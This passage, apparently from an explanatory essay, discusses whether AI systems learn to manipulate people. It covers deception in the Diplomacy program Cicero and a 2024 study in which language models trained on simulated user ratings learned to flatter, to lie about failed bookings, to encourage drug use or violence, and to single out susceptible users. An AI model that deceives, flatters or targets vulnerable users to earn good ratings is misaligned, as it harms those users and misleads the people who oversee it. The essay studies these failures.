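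Some of the dispute comes from different meanings of honesty. Cicero's filter checks each message against Cicero's current plan, but Cicero can later change that plan and break a promise that was honest when made. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception even if the speaker meant the promise, because the listener still acts on a false belief. By that standard, a program could deceive people even if every message matched its plan when sent.

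Conversation seems to contribute little to Cicero's success. Wongkamjan and colleagues had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. However, people may respond to messages differently than copies of Cicero do.

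Cicero almost certainly had threats to learn from. When Wongkamjan and colleagues prepared the parser for Diplomacy conversations, they had to add the verb "threaten" to its vocabulary. But Cicero's training did not reward a message for frightening someone. Its language model learned to write what people with the same plan would write, while self-play, which did reward winning, shaped its choice of moves. Cicero is therefore weak evidence about what a talking program would learn if winning depended on its messages.

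### Language models that learned to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did train a model on the effect of its words. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Training then made replies from the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more probable and those from the worst-rated sixteenth less probable. After a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings.

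| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | To report success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user who went ahead with a risky action and enjoyed it | To leave out the bad consequences |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

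In the therapy setting, the researchers also mixed users who approved of such encouragement with users who didn't. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give harmful replies to them and appropriate ones to everyone else.

To see why so few are enough, suppose susceptible users rate a harmful reply 9 and a good one 5, while other users rate the harmful reply 2 and the good one 7.

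| Policy, with 2% of users susceptible | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Harmful replies to everyone | 2.14 |
| Good replies to everyone | 6.96 |
| Harmful replies to susceptible users only | 7.04 |

Targeting adds only 0.08 to the average rating, but it raises the rating by 4 points in every conversation with a susceptible user, and the system is trained on individual conversations. The increase is the value of knowing who the user is, as in Overcooked when partners differ.

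At first the model was given descriptions of the users' characters, which identified susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues then removed this clue. In one version, susceptible users differed only in having red as their favourite colour instead of blue, and the model learned to target them even faster. It evidently didn't need a concept of gullibility, because it could use any marker that predicted good ratings.

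In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation went. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. The model therefore inferred something about users from their replies, much as AlphaExploitem infers an opponent's habits from earlier hands, though the model was often wrong.

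Attempts to prevent this worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to screen out harmful conversations before training stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned instead to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is the closest the study comes to intimidation, because the assistant avoids a bad rating by giving the user something to worry about.

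The study had no real users. The researchers argue that testing with them would be costly and might be unethical, and that the result matters as long as a small minority of people rate replies this way. They concede that some details are artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails. They found similar behaviour in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All these models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

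### Approval and winning

These experiments meet the conditions for learning to exploit people's psychology. The simulated user reacts to the model's words, the reaction determines the reward, and a language model can produce the behaviour without a long series of lucky steps. Yet the models learned mostly to flatter, encourage and lie. Frightening a user would presumably have led to a poor rating, and so to little reward.

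A program rewarded for winning gets the same score whether the opponent who resigns is miserable, furious or terrified, while a program rewarded for good ratings has to satisfy the user at the time of the rating, even if its advice harms them later. Fear is therefore one of the few reactions that could increase a program's reward in a contest but reduce it in a conversation rated by the user.

A program like Cicero whose messages were trained to win would face both incentives, because it needs allies, who can leave if it bullies them, and has rivals whom it might scare into retreating. Many threats in Diplomacy would be closer to a bluff than to intimidation. A player who withdraws from a border because a stronger neighbour credibly threatens to attack is acting sensibly, like the poker player who folds the queen. A program could learn to make such threats through self-play with other talking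 programs. It could learn to frighten someone into abandoning a position that no attack could take, the equivalent of folding the king, only if its training opponents sometimes did so.
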